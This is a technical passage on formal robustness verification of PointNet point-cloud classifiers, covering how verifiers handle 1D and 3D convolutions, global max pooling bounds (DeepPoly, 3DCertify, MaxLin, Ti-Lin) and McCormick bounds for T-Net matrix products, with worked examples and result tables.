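The weight array changes shape from 64 × 3 × 1 to 64 × 3 × 1 × 1, but all 192 weights keep their values. Because the two versions give the same output for every input, a proof for one also holds for the other. In PyTorch, the change takes a few lines of code before the export.

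The original TensorFlow code by Qi and colleagues uses 2D convolutions. It treats the cloud as an image with 1,024 rows, three columns and one channel. Each filter in the first layer covers a whole row, which is one point, and the later filters are 1×1. The PyTorch version introduced the 1D convolutions.

### What the error shows about the verifiers

NotImplementedError is the standard Python error for a case that a program's developers have not yet written code for. DNNV raised it while reading the network, so Neurify and Marabou never received anything to verify. The error therefore doesn't show whether these verifiers could compute bounds for PointNet's layers.

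DeepPoly is also among DNNV's 13 verifiers, so the same error would have stopped it there. But Lorenz and colleagues had already used DeepPoly without DNNV to certify PointNets in 2021, so the obstacle was in DNNV's front end.

DNNV supported ONNX broadly for its time. Shriver and colleagues counted 31 operations it could handle, compared with 12 for Marabou. Such counts can hide a gap like this one because ONNX uses a single operation, Conv, for convolutions in any number of dimensions. A tool can support Conv for images and still reject it for a list of points.

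DNNV probably lacked support for 1D convolutions because nobody had needed them. Shriver and colleagues tested it on 19 benchmarks from earlier verification papers, and they judged its supported operations sufficient for almost all existing benchmarks. Many of the 19 used the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and none used point clouds. The missing support therefore looks more like a result of the lag in point-cloud verification than a cause of it.

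DNNV already performs harder rewrites than the one PointNet needed. It removes batch normalisation, for example, by merging it into the layer before. If a layer computes Wx + b, and batch normalisation subtracts μ, divides by s, multiplies by γ and adds β, the combined result is

(γ/s)Wx + (γ/s)(b − μ) + β

This is again a linear layer, with new weights and a new constant. DNNV's *DNN Simplification* documentation describes this rewrite and several others, but none that turns a 1D convolution into a 2D one.

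### Other operations that would have caused trouble

Shriver and colleagues note that Neurify requires a series of convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, all with ReLUs. PointNet's maximum over the points doesn't fit this pattern, so changing the convolutions would not have been enough to make PointNet work with Neurify.

DNNV has an optional rewrite for max pooling, based on the identity

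max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

The last two terms add up to b, and the first adds a − b when a is larger. The formula compares only two values, so a maximum over many values takes several rounds. According to DNNV, a maximum over n values becomes about 2 log₂ n convolutions, each followed by a ReLU, or 20 extra convolutional layers for 1,024 points. The rewrite applies only if the ONNX file stores the maximum as a max-pooling operation.

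The T-Nets are a more serious obstacle. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, but a T-Net computes its matrix from the point cloud. When the points move, both the matrix and the input it multiplies change, so the product is not linear. DNNV can convert some matrix multiplications into standard layers, but not this one, because a standard layer needs fixed weights.

Marabou would have trouble with the same step. It supports piecewise-linear functions such as the ReLU and the maximum, but the product of two variables is not piecewise linear. Removing the T-Nets avoids this problem, but Marabou's exact search would still have to handle up to 1.4 million ReLUs for a cloud of 1,024 points. The search would be unlikely to finish except for very small changes to the input.

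### Real 3D convolution

Some other point-cloud networks do use 3D convolution. They sort the points into a grid of small cubes, or voxels, and store one or more numbers for each. A filter, typically three by three by three cubes, then moves through the grid in all three directions.

At each position, a 3×3×3 filter multiplies 27 cells per channel by its weights, sums the results and adds a constant. A 3×3 filter does the same in 2D with nine pixels per channel. The third dimension only changes which cells go into the sum, so a 3D convolution is as linear as a 2D one, and a verifier can propagate linear bounds through it without losing precision.

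The convolutions differ in the amount of computation. The table compares three layers, assuming that the output has as many positions as the input. The last two rows give the number of weights and multiplications for one input channel and one output channel.

| | PointNet layer, 1,024 points | 2D convolution, 32 × 32 image | 3D convolution, 32 × 32 × 32 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 1,024 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
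| Weights | 1 | 9 | 27 |
| Multiplications | 1,024 | 9,216 | 884,736 |

The 3D convolution needs 96 times as many multiplications as the 2D one and has 32 times as many outputs. If a ReLU follows each output, the verifier also has 32 times as many places where it may lose precision. PointNet's own layer needs the least computation of the three.

### Star sets

ImageStar, the method that Sarker and colleagues first planned to use, shows why convolutions are easy for a verifier. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, introduced it as a version of an older description of sets, the star set. A star set contains all inputs of the form

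x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ

Here c is the centre, for example the original image. Each generator vᵢ is a direction in which the input can change, and the coefficient αᵢ sets how far. Linear inequalities limit the coefficients. In an ImageStar, c and all the generators are images.

Suppose one pixel of a small grey image can become up to 2 units brighter or darker. One generator is enough to represent this change. It has the value 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else, and α₁ lies between −2 and 2.

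To pass this set through a convolution, the verifier applies the filter to the centre and to each generator separately. With W ∗ x for the filter's weighted sums, the result is

W ∗ x + b = (W ∗ c + b) + α₁(W ∗ v₁) + … + αₘ(W ∗ vₘ)

The constant b is added only to the centre, and the limits on the coefficients stay the same. The new star set contains exactly the outputs that the layer can produce. This calculation does not depend on the number of directions in which the filter moves.

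Max pooling and ReLUs are harder to analyze exactly. Tran and colleagues give an example in which α lies between −2 and 2, and the largest value in a small region is 4 + α when α is above −1 and 3 when it is below. An exact analysis splits the set at α = −1 and continues with both parts. Every undecided maximum can cause another split, so the number of sets can grow exponentially.

The approximate analysis keeps one set and introduces a new variable β for the maximum, with the conditions β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6. At α = −2 the true maximum is 3, but these conditions allow any value from 3 to 6. Linear bounds introduce the same kind of slack.

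Tran and colleagues used ImageStars to verify VGG16 and VGG19, two large image networks, for small sets of images derived from adversarial attacks. Large networks are easier to verify when the input can change in only a few directions, because the input set then starts with few generators.

### How large the sets become

If every pixel of a 32 × 32 image can change independently, the set needs 1,024 generators with 1,024 numbers each. That is about a million numbers, or about 4 megabytes at four bytes per number. A 32 × 32 × 32 grid needs 32,768 generators with 32,768 numbers each, which is more than a billion numbers, or about 4.3 gigabytes. If the first convolution has 16 output channels, the grid's set grows to almost 70 gigabytes. Not storing zeros can save memory, but this helps less after each convolution, because the filter spreads every change to neighbouring cells.

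The same calculation shows that Sarker and colleagues could, in principle, have continued with ImageStar to verify a PointNet without T-Nets, by writing its shared layers as one-by-one convolutions. Such a network consists entirely of layers for which Tran and colleagues give a rule: convolutions, batch normalisation, ReLUs, max pooling and fully connected layers.

Memory would have been a problem for large clouds. A cloud of 1,024 points needs 3,072 generators, one for each coordinate. After the last shared layer, each generator has a value for each of 1,024 features at each of the 1,024 points. That makes 3.2 billion values, or about 13 gigabytes, before counting the variables that undecided ReLUs add. For 64 points, the same calculation gives about 50 megabytes. Neither calculation involves 3D convolution, and the difference comes entirely from the number of points.

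### VolumeStar

NNV has since gained support for real 3D convolution. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the toolbox that includes VolumeStar, a star set whose centre and generators are videos or medical volumes. Each is an array with dimensions for height, width, channels and frames. For a medical scan, the frames are slices through the body.

VolumeStar uses the same formula as ImageStar. If every pixel in every frame can change by up to epsilon, each coefficient lies between −epsilon and epsilon. NNV3 uses the same underlying code for both, with additional rules for three-dimensional layers.

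Earlier work on video avoided 3D convolution. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) computed upper and lower bounds on the largest safe change for networks that process each frame with 2D convolutions and then combine the frames with a recurrent network. Tumlin and colleagues call it the only previous formal verification of video classifiers, but note that it covered changes to the optical flow (the apparent movement between frames) and not direct changes to the pixels.

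VolumeStar was tested on a network that classifies four-frame videos of handwritten digits, with ten videos for each perturbation limit (epsilon). The limits were one, two and three steps of brightness on a 255-step scale.

| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust | Unknown | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 7 of 10 | 3 | 35.5 seconds |
| 2/255 | 7 of 10 | 3 | 37.9 seconds |
| 3/255 | 7 of 10 | 3 | 36.5 seconds |

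Tripling epsilon barely changed the number of proofs or the running time. Perhaps the same three videos were difficult each time, but ten videos are too few to show how the method behaves at larger epsilons. Tumlin and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that the method works. They say that more frames and larger images increase memory use and running time, as one would expect from the growth of the generators.

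Four frames of handwritten digits are also very different from a LiDAR scan. VolumeStar could in principle handle the 3D convolutions of a voxel network, but it covers only changes to the numbers in the cells. Moving a point can shift it from one cell to another, and the verifier would need a separate way to describe this.

### Support in current tools

NNV's *Supported Architectures & Layers* documentation lists convolutions in one, two and three dimensions. It lists max pooling only in two dimensions, which is enough for PointNet if the point cloud is stored as an image one pixel wide. NNV can also import ONNX files, so users no longer need a MATLAB version of the network.

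The T-Nets remain a problem because none of the layers in the documentation multiplies two inputs that can both change. The documentation does list vision transformers, whose attention layers need such a multiplication, but Tumlin and colleagues say NNV3 does not yet handle attention.

3DVerifier accepts both PointNet's 1D convolutions and its T-Nets. DNNV is still available but requires Python 3.7 to 3.9, so repeating the *PCV* experiment would mean using an old version of Python as well as the rewritten convolutions.

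NNV seems to have few alternatives for verifying networks that use true 3D convolution. Its documentation compares it with 13 other verifiers, including Marabou, nnenum and α,β-CROWN, and marks none of them as supporting 3D data. This comparison is the NNV developers' own assessment, and it omits 3DCertify and 3DVerifier, which verify networks that process 3D data without 3D convolution.

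## Global max pooling over all points

Global max pooling can loosen a verifier's linear bounds much more than PointNet's ReLUs do, because it takes the maximum of each feature over the whole cloud. In an image network, a typical pooling window covers two by two pixels, so the verifier bounds the maximum of four numbers. For a cloud of 1,024 points, each of PointNet's 1,024 pooled features is the maximum of 1,024 numbers.

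### Why more points make the maximum harder to bound

If the same point has the largest value of a feature in every permitted cloud, pooling copies that value and adds no imprecision to the verifier's bounds. The verifier can prove that a point always has the largest value when the point's lower bound is above every other point's upper bound. For example, if x₁ lies between −1 and −0.1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, the maximum is always x₂.

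This happens less often in large clouds. The points lie on the surface of an object, so going from 64 to 1,024 points cuts the distance between neighbours to about a quarter. Neighbouring points have similar coordinates and therefore tend to have similar features. Even a small shift can make the ranges of their feature values overlap, and the verifier then has to allow for several points that could have the maximum value.

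A lower bound is still easy to find because the maximum is at least as large as every input. Any input will do, and DeepPoly uses the one with the highest lower bound. But no single input works as an upper bound, because another might exceed it. DeepPoly therefore uses a constant, the highest value any input can reach.

LiRPA, the other image verifier that 3DCertify can use, had no rule for max pooling, so Lorenz and colleagues had to add one.

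### A constant bound and a sloping one

Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the problem with y = max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ lies between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Either input can be the larger one. DeepPoly's bounds are

x₂ ≤ y ≤ 1

For y alone, the upper bound of 1 is exact, because y equals 1 when x₂ does. The verifier loses precision when later layers combine y with other features. Suppose another feature always equals x₂, and the next layer computes y − x₂. The maximum of this difference is 0.25, at x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0. DeepPoly's upper bound replaces y with the constant 1, which doesn't fall when x₂ does. The verifier can therefore only prove that the difference is at most 1 − x₂, which can be as high as 1.

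3DCertify looks for an upper bound that falls with the inputs. It considers two cases, y = x₁ where x₁ is larger and y = x₂ where x₂ is larger. Following each case separately would multiply the cases, as in the exact star-set analysis, so 3DCertify computes the convex hull of the two, the smallest convex shape that contains both. Two planes form its upper side:

y ≤ 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂

y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂

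DeepPoly can use only one upper plane per neuron. 3DCertify picks the one with the lower peak over the permitted inputs. The first plane rises to 1.25 and the second only to 1, so the final bounds are

x₂ ≤ y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂

The verifier now finds that y − x₂ is at most 0.25 − 0.25x₂, and therefore at most 0.25, which is the exact answer.

### Groups of up to ten

The maximum is a convex function, so a linear upper bound that holds at the corners of the input range also holds everywhere in between. The example has four corners:

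| x₁ | x₂ | Maximum | 0.25 + 0.75x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With n inputs there are 2ⁿ corners, so a two-by-two pooling window has 16, while a maximum over 1,024 points has about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Lorenz and colleagues compute the hull with the double description method, which converts between a shape's corners and the inequalities that describe it. The computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so they could not apply the method to a whole cloud.

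3DCertify solves this by taking the maximum in stages. To pool 16 values, it bounds the maximum of the first eight and the maximum of the last eight, then bounds the larger of these two results. No group has more than ten inputs, which limits the number of corners to 1,024.

With groups of ten, 1,024 values become 103 after one round, 11 after two, 2 after three and 1 after four. A cloud of 64 points needs two rounds. Each round starts from the previous round's bounds, so additional rounds can loosen the bounds further.

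The sloping bound is strictly better than the constant in the example, but Lorenz and colleagues say they cannot prove this for every case and rely on experiments to show that it usually helps.

### Certified shares from 16 to 1,024 points

Lorenz and colleagues tested three pooling rules, including one from the image verifier CNN-Cert, against rotations of up to 3 degrees about the vertical axis, without splitting the range of angles. They trained a separate PointNet for each cloud size. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified objects that they certified.

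| Points | CNN-Cert's rule | DeepPoly | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.7 | 95.1 | 97.5 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| 128 | 2.2 | 72.2 | 81.1 |
| 256 | 4.4 | 51.1 | 66.7 |
| 512 | 5.6 | 39.3 | 49.4 |
| 1,024 | 6.7 | 28.1 | 37.1 |

The DeepPoly and 3DCertify rules perform almost equally well on clouds of up to 64 points. 3DCertify's lead is largest at 256 points, where it certifies 15.6 percentage points more than DeepPoly, but the share it certifies falls steeply as the clouds grow. CNN-Cert's rule fails in almost every case, although it was designed for max pooling in image networks. Mu and colleagues tried to adapt that rule to point clouds and found the computation unmanageable.

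Splitting the angles would probably raise the shares for large clouds, as it did on 64 points. Narrower angle intervals give each feature a smaller range, so fewer points could have the maximum value.

Each row in the table belongs to a different network, so the fall could mean that networks for larger clouds are less robust. Mu and colleagues provide some evidence against this. Their gradient-based attack on five-layer max-pooling PointNets needed an average shift of 0.0222 on clouds of 64 points and 0.0345 on clouds of 1,024 points, so the network for larger clouds seemed harder to fool.

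On the same small networks, 3DCertify's average certified radius hardly changed, from 0.0079 at 64 points to 0.0085 at 1,024. Taking the maximum over more points therefore doesn't always weaken the proofs. These tests shifted points independently instead of rotating them, and the networks had fewer layers, so the results are not directly comparable with the table. Perhaps less slack builds up before and after the pooling in small networks.

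### Average pooling

An average over the points is also symmetric, and it is linear:

y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

A verifier can bound average pooling exactly for any number of points. If max pooling were the only obstacle, replacing it with average pooling should make PointNet easy to verify.

Lorenz and colleagues tested this on networks with both kinds of pooling, against independent shifts of up to 0.01 in every coordinate. They also compared three ways of training:

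- Natural training uses the original clouds.
- Adversarial training changes each cloud slightly in a direction that increases the network's error, and trains on the result. They used a fast one-step attack for this, because stronger attacks would have taken too long.
- Provable training computes interval bounds during training and teaches the network to give the right answer even for the worst outputs that those bounds allow.

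The table gives accuracy and the certified share of correctly classified objects, in percent.

| Pooling | Training | Accuracy, 64 points | Certified, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Natural | 85.7 | 0.0 | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| Maximum | Adversarial | 84.4 | 22.2 | 85.6 | 3.2 |
| Maximum | Provable | 77.6 | 91.4 | 79.1 | 84.7 |
| Average | Natural | 81.9 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 0.0 |
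| Average | Adversarial | 80.1 | 47.7 | 80.7 | 43.7 |
| Average | Provable | 72.7 | 85.3 | 72.6 | 76.7 |

The verifier certified nothing for naturally trained networks with either kind of pooling. DeepPoly handles the average exactly, so the maximum cannot be the whole problem. Either the ReLU bounds were too loose or the networks were not robust to shifts of this size.

The adversarially trained networks show the effect of max pooling more clearly. Increasing the cloud from 64 to 256 points cut the certified share from 22.2 to 3.2 percent with max pooling, but only from 47.7 to 43.7 percent with average pooling. If larger clouds made the networks themselves much less robust, the share should have dropped sharply with average pooling too. Most of the drop with max pooling therefore probably comes from the verifier.

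### Training a network that is easier to verify

Provable training raised the certified share for max pooling on 64 points from zero to 91.4 percent, with the same architecture and verifier. So the failure on the naturally trained network does not mean that global max pooling is impossible to verify.

Provable training makes the network resist more perturbations, but it also favours weights for which the bounds stay tight, and these figures don't separate the two effects. Attacks could help separate them, since each successful attack within 0.01 would identify an object that no sound verifier could certify. The attacks by Mu and colleagues needed more than twice that shift on average, which suggests that many naturally trained networks are more robust than one would conclude from the zero. But their networks were different, and some objects may have needed a much smaller shift than the average.

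The improvement comes with a drop in accuracy of 8.1 percentage points on 64-point clouds. Because the certified shares exclude misclassified objects, they need to be multiplied by accuracy. The result suggests that the provably trained network gives a correct and certified answer for about 71 percent of all objects, compared with about 62 percent for average pooling.

Average pooling has lower accuracy and a lower certified share than max pooling here, even though it is easier to verify. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the lower certified share to the training method, whose interval bounds are less precise for an average than for a maximum. They conclude that max pooling is the best choice for both accuracy and provable robustness.

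They also used the provable method to train a max-pooling network on clouds of 2,048 points. It reached 77.4 percent accuracy, and they certified 94.9 percent of the objects it classified correctly, a larger share than with 64 or 256 points. Max pooling over thousands of points therefore does not necessarily prevent a robustness proof if the network is trained for verification.

### MaxLin's formula

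Two later verifiers, Ti-Lin and MaxLin, replace the convex hull with formulas. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* introduced MaxLin, which needs only the two highest upper bounds among the inputs.

Let x be the input with the highest upper bound, with a range from l to u, and let v be the second-highest upper bound. If l is at least v, x always wins and the maximum equals x. Otherwise, the upper bound is

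y ≤ v + (u − v)(x − l) / (u − l)

None of the other inputs can exceed v, so y is at most max(x, v). The graph of max(x, v) against x is flat at v and then rises at 45 degrees. MaxLin connects the two ends of this graph with a straight line, which lies on or above the graph everywhere. The upper line for a ReLU is constructed the same way, with v equal to zero.

In the earlier example, x₂ has the highest upper bound, so l = 0, u = 1 and v = 0.25. The formula gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂, the same bound that 3DCertify obtained from the convex hull. MaxLin can apply the formula to any number of inputs at once, without dividing them into groups, and takes about as long as DeepPoly.

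For the lower bound, MaxLin uses the input whose range has the highest midpoint. If one input ranges from 0 to 0.2 and another from −0.1 to 1, DeepPoly chooses the first and MaxLin chooses the second.

The sloping upper bound becomes less useful when several inputs have almost the same upper bound. If a third input in the example could reach 0.98, the formula would give 0.98 + 0.02x₂, which is almost constant. Large clouds probably produce many near-ties because they contain many neighbouring points with similar features.

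### What Ti-Lin minimises

Xiao, Chen and colleagues first released Ti-Lin in 2022 and describe it in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2025). Ti-Lin chooses its linear bounds to minimise the volume between the upper and lower planes over the range of the inputs. Xiao is also the first author of the MaxLin paper.

For an upper plane, this means minimising its height at the centre of that range, which in the example is x₁ = −0.375 and x₂ = 0.5. DeepPoly's constant has height 1 there, while both planes from the convex hull have height 0.625.

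No valid plane can be lower than 0.625 at the centre. The maximum is 0.25 at the corner (0.25, 0) and 1 at the opposite corner (−1, 1). A valid plane must be at least that high at each corner, and its height at the centre is the average of its heights at the two.

The same argument works for more inputs. When the bounds don't determine which input is largest, the lowest height an upper plane can have at the centre is (u + v)/2, halfway between the two highest upper bounds. MaxLin's formula gives this value, so its upper plane is as tight as any other by Ti-Lin's measure. Any difference between the two verifiers must come from how they choose among equally tight bounds. MaxLin's upper plane never rises above the highest upper bound, whereas the hull's other plane rises to 1.25 in the example.

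The MaxLin paper explains the method's advantage differently. It measures the volume for a ReLU and the maximum together, because errors from the ReLU also affect the maximum, and claims that its upper bound is the tightest possible for this pair.

### Results on PointNet

The MaxLin paper compares four pooling rules on naturally trained PointNets from 3DCertify, with independent shifts of up to 0.005. It mentions seven networks but reports results for only five. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified objects certified using each rule.

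| Points | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 32 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 64.6 |
| 64 | 32.6 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 47.7 |
| 128 | 4.5 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| 256 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* uses 100 test objects, so some of these differences amount to only a few objects. MaxLin certified about three more objects than 3DCertify at 128 points and about six more at 64 points, where its lead was seven percentage points.

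With 64 points, 3DCertify certified 40.7 percent in this test, compared with none in the earlier test, which used twice the epsilon. A naturally trained PointNet can therefore be provably robust, but only to smaller shifts.

All four rules fail on almost every object at 256 points. According to the paper, 3DCertify and MaxLin tie at both 16 and 256 points because the perturbation is too small to show a difference. That is plausible for 16 points, but at 256 points too small a perturbation would have produced many proofs instead of only about four. More likely, the perturbation at 256 points was too large for either rule, with many candidate points for each maximum.

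In the MaxLin comparison, Ti-Lin certified fewer objects than 3DCertify at 64 points and above, and fewer than DeepPoly's simple constant at 128 points. A bound with the smallest volume at one layer can lead to a worse result at the output, because later layers depend on some directions of the input range more than others. Xiao and colleagues report that Ti-Lin improved certified accuracy by up to 78.6 percent over earlier methods, in tests that included PointNet. The MaxLin comparison used the 2022 version of Ti-Lin, so the published version may perform better.

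On image networks, MaxLin's certified radii were up to 40 percent larger than 3DCertify's, but 1.4 percent smaller on one of the 11 networks compared.

### Other ways to bound the maximum

Some image verifiers compute bounds for several neurons together, which preserves more of the relationships between them. In the worst case, the number of constraints grows exponentially, and the MaxLin paper notes that these methods cannot verify a large model on a single input within a day. A PointNet with 1,024 undecided maxima would be difficult for them to verify.

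*CAPM* (Bai, 2025) presents another verifier for convolutional networks with max pooling. It uses a dual network, which replaces the search for the worst output with a related problem whose solutions give valid bounds. In one comparison, CAPM reached a verification bound of 98 percent, compared with 73 percent for DeepPoly.

CAPM's running time grows in proportion to the size of the pooling window. A window of four pixels adds little time, but a PointNet with 1,024 points pools over the whole cloud, which multiplies that part of the running time by 256. CAPM's advantage on image networks might therefore not carry over to point clouds.

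### A mistake in 3DVerifier's printed rule

3DVerifier also has its own rule for max pooling, which Mu and colleagues say they based on DeepPoly's. When no point is certain to have the largest value, they use the input with the highest lower bound as a lower bound for the maximum, as DeepPoly does, and the input with the highest upper bound as an upper bound. The preprint and the journal version contain the same rule.

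This rule is not sound. In the earlier example, x₂ has the highest upper bound, so the rule gives y ≤ x₂. At x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0, the rule limits the maximum to at most 0, but the maximum is 0.25.

Since x₂ also has the highest lower bound, the two bounds together give y = x₂, so the verifier would ignore the cases where x₁ is larger. These cases make up only 2.5 percent of the input range in this example, so a few random tests could easily miss them. With hundreds of points, many more could exceed the chosen one.

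DeepPoly's actual upper bound is a constant, the highest value this input can reach, rather than the input itself. Mu and colleagues may have written the input where they meant that constant. If the released code uses the constant, its rule is sound and only the paper's text is wrong. If the code uses the printed rule, 3DVerifier can certify a non-robust network as robust.

The published results are compatible with either explanation. The table compares average certified radii for five-layer networks without T-Nets, all under independent shifts.

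| Points | Pooling | 3DCertify | 3DVerifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Average | 0.0080 | 0.0122 | +53% |
| 64 | Maximum | 0.0079 | 0.0137 | +73% |
| 512 | Average | 0.0063 | 0.0104 | +65% |
| 512 | Maximum | 0.0070 | 0.0108 | +54% |

3DVerifier certifies larger radii with both max and average pooling. An unsound upper bound could explain the max-pooling result, but average pooling doesn't use that bound. The advantage is greater for max pooling at 64 points and for average pooling at 512, so the figures don't clearly show that the max-pooling bound is responsible.

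The attacks don't show whether the verifier is sound either. In these tests, the average certified radius is always below the average shift that the attacks needed, as it should be for a sound verifier. But an attack could still have succeeded within the certified radius of an individual cloud, which would prove that the verifier is unsound.

If the code follows the printed rule, the max-pooling radii, including the 0.0137 for 64 points, are not proven. The average-pooling results without T-Nets would still be valid. The T-Net that Mu and colleagues describe contains its own global maximum, so some results with T-Nets could be affected even when the main network uses an average. Correcting the code would be simple, since either DeepPoly's constant or MaxLin's formula would give a valid upper bound, but the certified radii would then have to be recomputed.

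## Learned transformation matrices

A T-Net's matrix depends on the same points it multiplies, so a verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain numbers. No other layer of PointNet requires this. Lorenz and colleagues left the T-Nets out because existing verifiers based on linear relaxation could not compute efficient bounds for them. Mu and colleagues published such bounds a year later.

### Two uncertain factors

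If a point's x-coordinate lies between 0.19 and 0.21 and an ordinary layer multiplies it by a fixed weight of 1, the product stays in that range. If the weight is instead an entry in a T-Net's matrix that lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the product can be anywhere from 0.171 to 0.231, a range three times as wide.

The range for m is also loose because a T-Net contains its own ReLUs and global maximum. The network multiplies every point by the same matrix, so a loose bound on one entry affects the whole cloud.

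The range from 0.171 to 0.231 also comes from treating x and m as independent, although both depend on the same points. If m falls from 1.1 to 0.9 as x rises, following m = 3 − 10x, the product stays between 0.189 and 0.209. A good verifier has to track how x and m vary together.

Without T-Nets, PointNet is piecewise linear. One T-Net makes the pieces quadratic because it multiplies the points by a matrix computed from those same points, and a second raises the degree to four. Splitting the inputs into more cases never makes these products exactly linear.

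A T-Net with a 3-by-3 matrix needs nine products per point. The 64-by-64 matrix in the original PointNet needs 4,096 per point, or about 4.2 million for a cloud of 1,024 points.

### Planes above and below a product

Let x lie between l_x and u_x, and m between l_m and u_m. Neither x − l_x nor m − l_m can be negative, so

(x − l_x)(m − l_m) ≥ 0

Multiplying this out gives a lower bound on the product:

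xm ≥ l_m x + l_x m − l_x l_m

The difference u_m − m cannot be negative either, so (x − l_x)(u_m − m) ≥ 0. This gives the upper bound

xm ≤ u_m x + l_x m − l_x u_m

Both bounds are linear in x and m, so each forms a plane over the rectangle of permitted values. Mu (2023), in *Assessment of the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (DNNs)*, calls the pair the McCormick envelope, the usual name in optimisation.

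For the ranges above, the bounds are

0.9x + 0.19m − 0.171 ≤ xm ≤ 1.1x + 0.19m − 0.209

At x = 0.2 and m = 1, where the true product is 0.2, the bounds allow values from 0.199 to 0.201. They also preserve the relationship between x and m. Substituting m = 3 − 10x gives a lower bound of 0.399 − x and an upper bound of 0.361 − 0.8x, which together yield the exact range of 0.189 to 0.209.

The gap between the planes is (u_m − l_m)(x − l_x), which is at most the product of the widths of the two ranges, here 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. A larger epsilon usually widens both ranges, and if both become 10 times as wide, the largest gap becomes 100 times as large.

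The same argument with u_x in place of l_x gives two more valid planes:

xm ≥ u_m x + u_x m − u_x u_m

xm ≤ l_m x + u_x m − u_x l_m

Mu and colleagues look for the planes that minimize the volume between them and the product. The two lower planes tie by this measure, as do the two upper planes, so 3DVerifier always uses the pair with l_x.

### Forward and backward propagation

3DVerifier's backward substitution splits into two branches at a multiplication, one through the T-Net and the other directly to the points. Following both branches again for every neuron in every later layer would take a lot of computation.

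3DVerifier traces the two factors of the multiplication back to the input only once. In the forward step, it takes the linear bounds it already has on both factors and inserts them into the planes that bound the product. This gives linear bounds on the product in terms of the input coordinates. To bound a later layer, it substitutes backwards as far as the product, then uses these stored bounds to express the result directly in terms of the input.

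The shortcut can lose some precision because the verifier bounds each product separately, before later layers combine them. If a later layer subtracts two products that depend on the same intermediate neuron, full backward substitution could cancel part of that neuron's contribution before bounding it.

Mu and colleagues took the planes and the combined propagation from a 2020 verifier that Shi, Zhang and colleagues built for transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers also multiply pairs of computed values. The main tool for bounding a T-Net's products was therefore available a year before 3DCertify.

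### A worked example

The small network used earlier to explain linear bounds comes from Mu and colleagues, and its remaining layers contain two multiplications. Its inputs are p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. With epsilon 1, p₁ lies between 0 and 2, and p₂ between −1 and 1. The layers before the multiplications compute

s = ReLU(p₁ + p₂) + ReLU(p₂ − p₁)

t = ReLU(p₂ − p₁)

The network then multiplies s by p₁ and t by p₂, much as a T-Net's matrix multiplies the points it came from. Its two outputs are

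y₁ = p₁s

y₂ = p₂t − p₁s

For the original input, y₁ is 1 and y₂ is −1, so y₁ is the score of the correct class.

The linear bounds on s are p₁ + p₂ and 0.5p₁ + p₂ + 1.5, which put s between −1 and 3.5. The bounds on t are 0 and −0.25p₁ + 0.25p₂ + 0.75, which put t between 0 and 1.

To bound p₁s, the verifier uses s as x and p₁ as m in the formulas above, with l_x = −1, l_m = 0 and u_m = 2. This gives

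−p₁ ≤ p₁s ≤ 2s − p₁ + 2

Replacing s with its upper line turns the right side into 2p₂ + 5. The product therefore lies between −2 and 7. The planes for p₂t are −t and t, so p₂t lies between −1 and 1.

The bounds on y₂ follow by subtraction:

0.25p₁ − 2.25p₂ − 5.75 ≤ y₂ ≤ 0.75p₁ + 0.25p₂ + 0.75

The table compares the recomputed ranges with the exact ones.

| Quantity | Range from the bounds | Exact range |
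|---|---|---|
| s | −1 to 3.5 | 0 to 3 |
| t | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| y₁ = p₁s | −2 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| p₂t | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| y₂ | −8 to 2.5 | −6 to 1 |
| y₁ − y₂ | −4.5 to 15 | −1 to 12 |

The published example differs in two places. It gives −1 as the lower bound on y₁, but the bound is −p₁ and p₁ can reach 2, so the correct value is −2. It also gives the range of y₁ − y₂ as −3.5 to 3. The lower end is wrong because it uses the incorrect −1, and the upper end should be 15 because the bounds allow y₁ to be as high as 7 and y₂ as low as −8.

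These mistakes don't change the conclusion that the proof fails at epsilon 1. The network actually isn't robust there, because at p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, y₁ is 0 and y₂ is 1, so it predicts the wrong class.

Mu and colleagues then reduce epsilon until they can prove that y₁ is at least as large as y₂. The inequality holds up to an epsilon of 5/6, but their bounds prove it only up to 0.5. Some of the looseness comes from the lower line for s rather than the multiplication. With the interval bound s ≥ 0, the lower bound on y₁ at epsilon 1 would be 0 instead of −2.

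### How much T-Nets improve accuracy

Mu and colleagues trained three networks to measure the benefit of a T-Net. They describe the results as training accuracy.

| Network | Layers | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without T-Net | 7 | 443,656 | 72.94% |
| Without T-Net | 13 | 822,472 | 74.07% |
| With T-Net | 13 | 645,425 | 81.31% |

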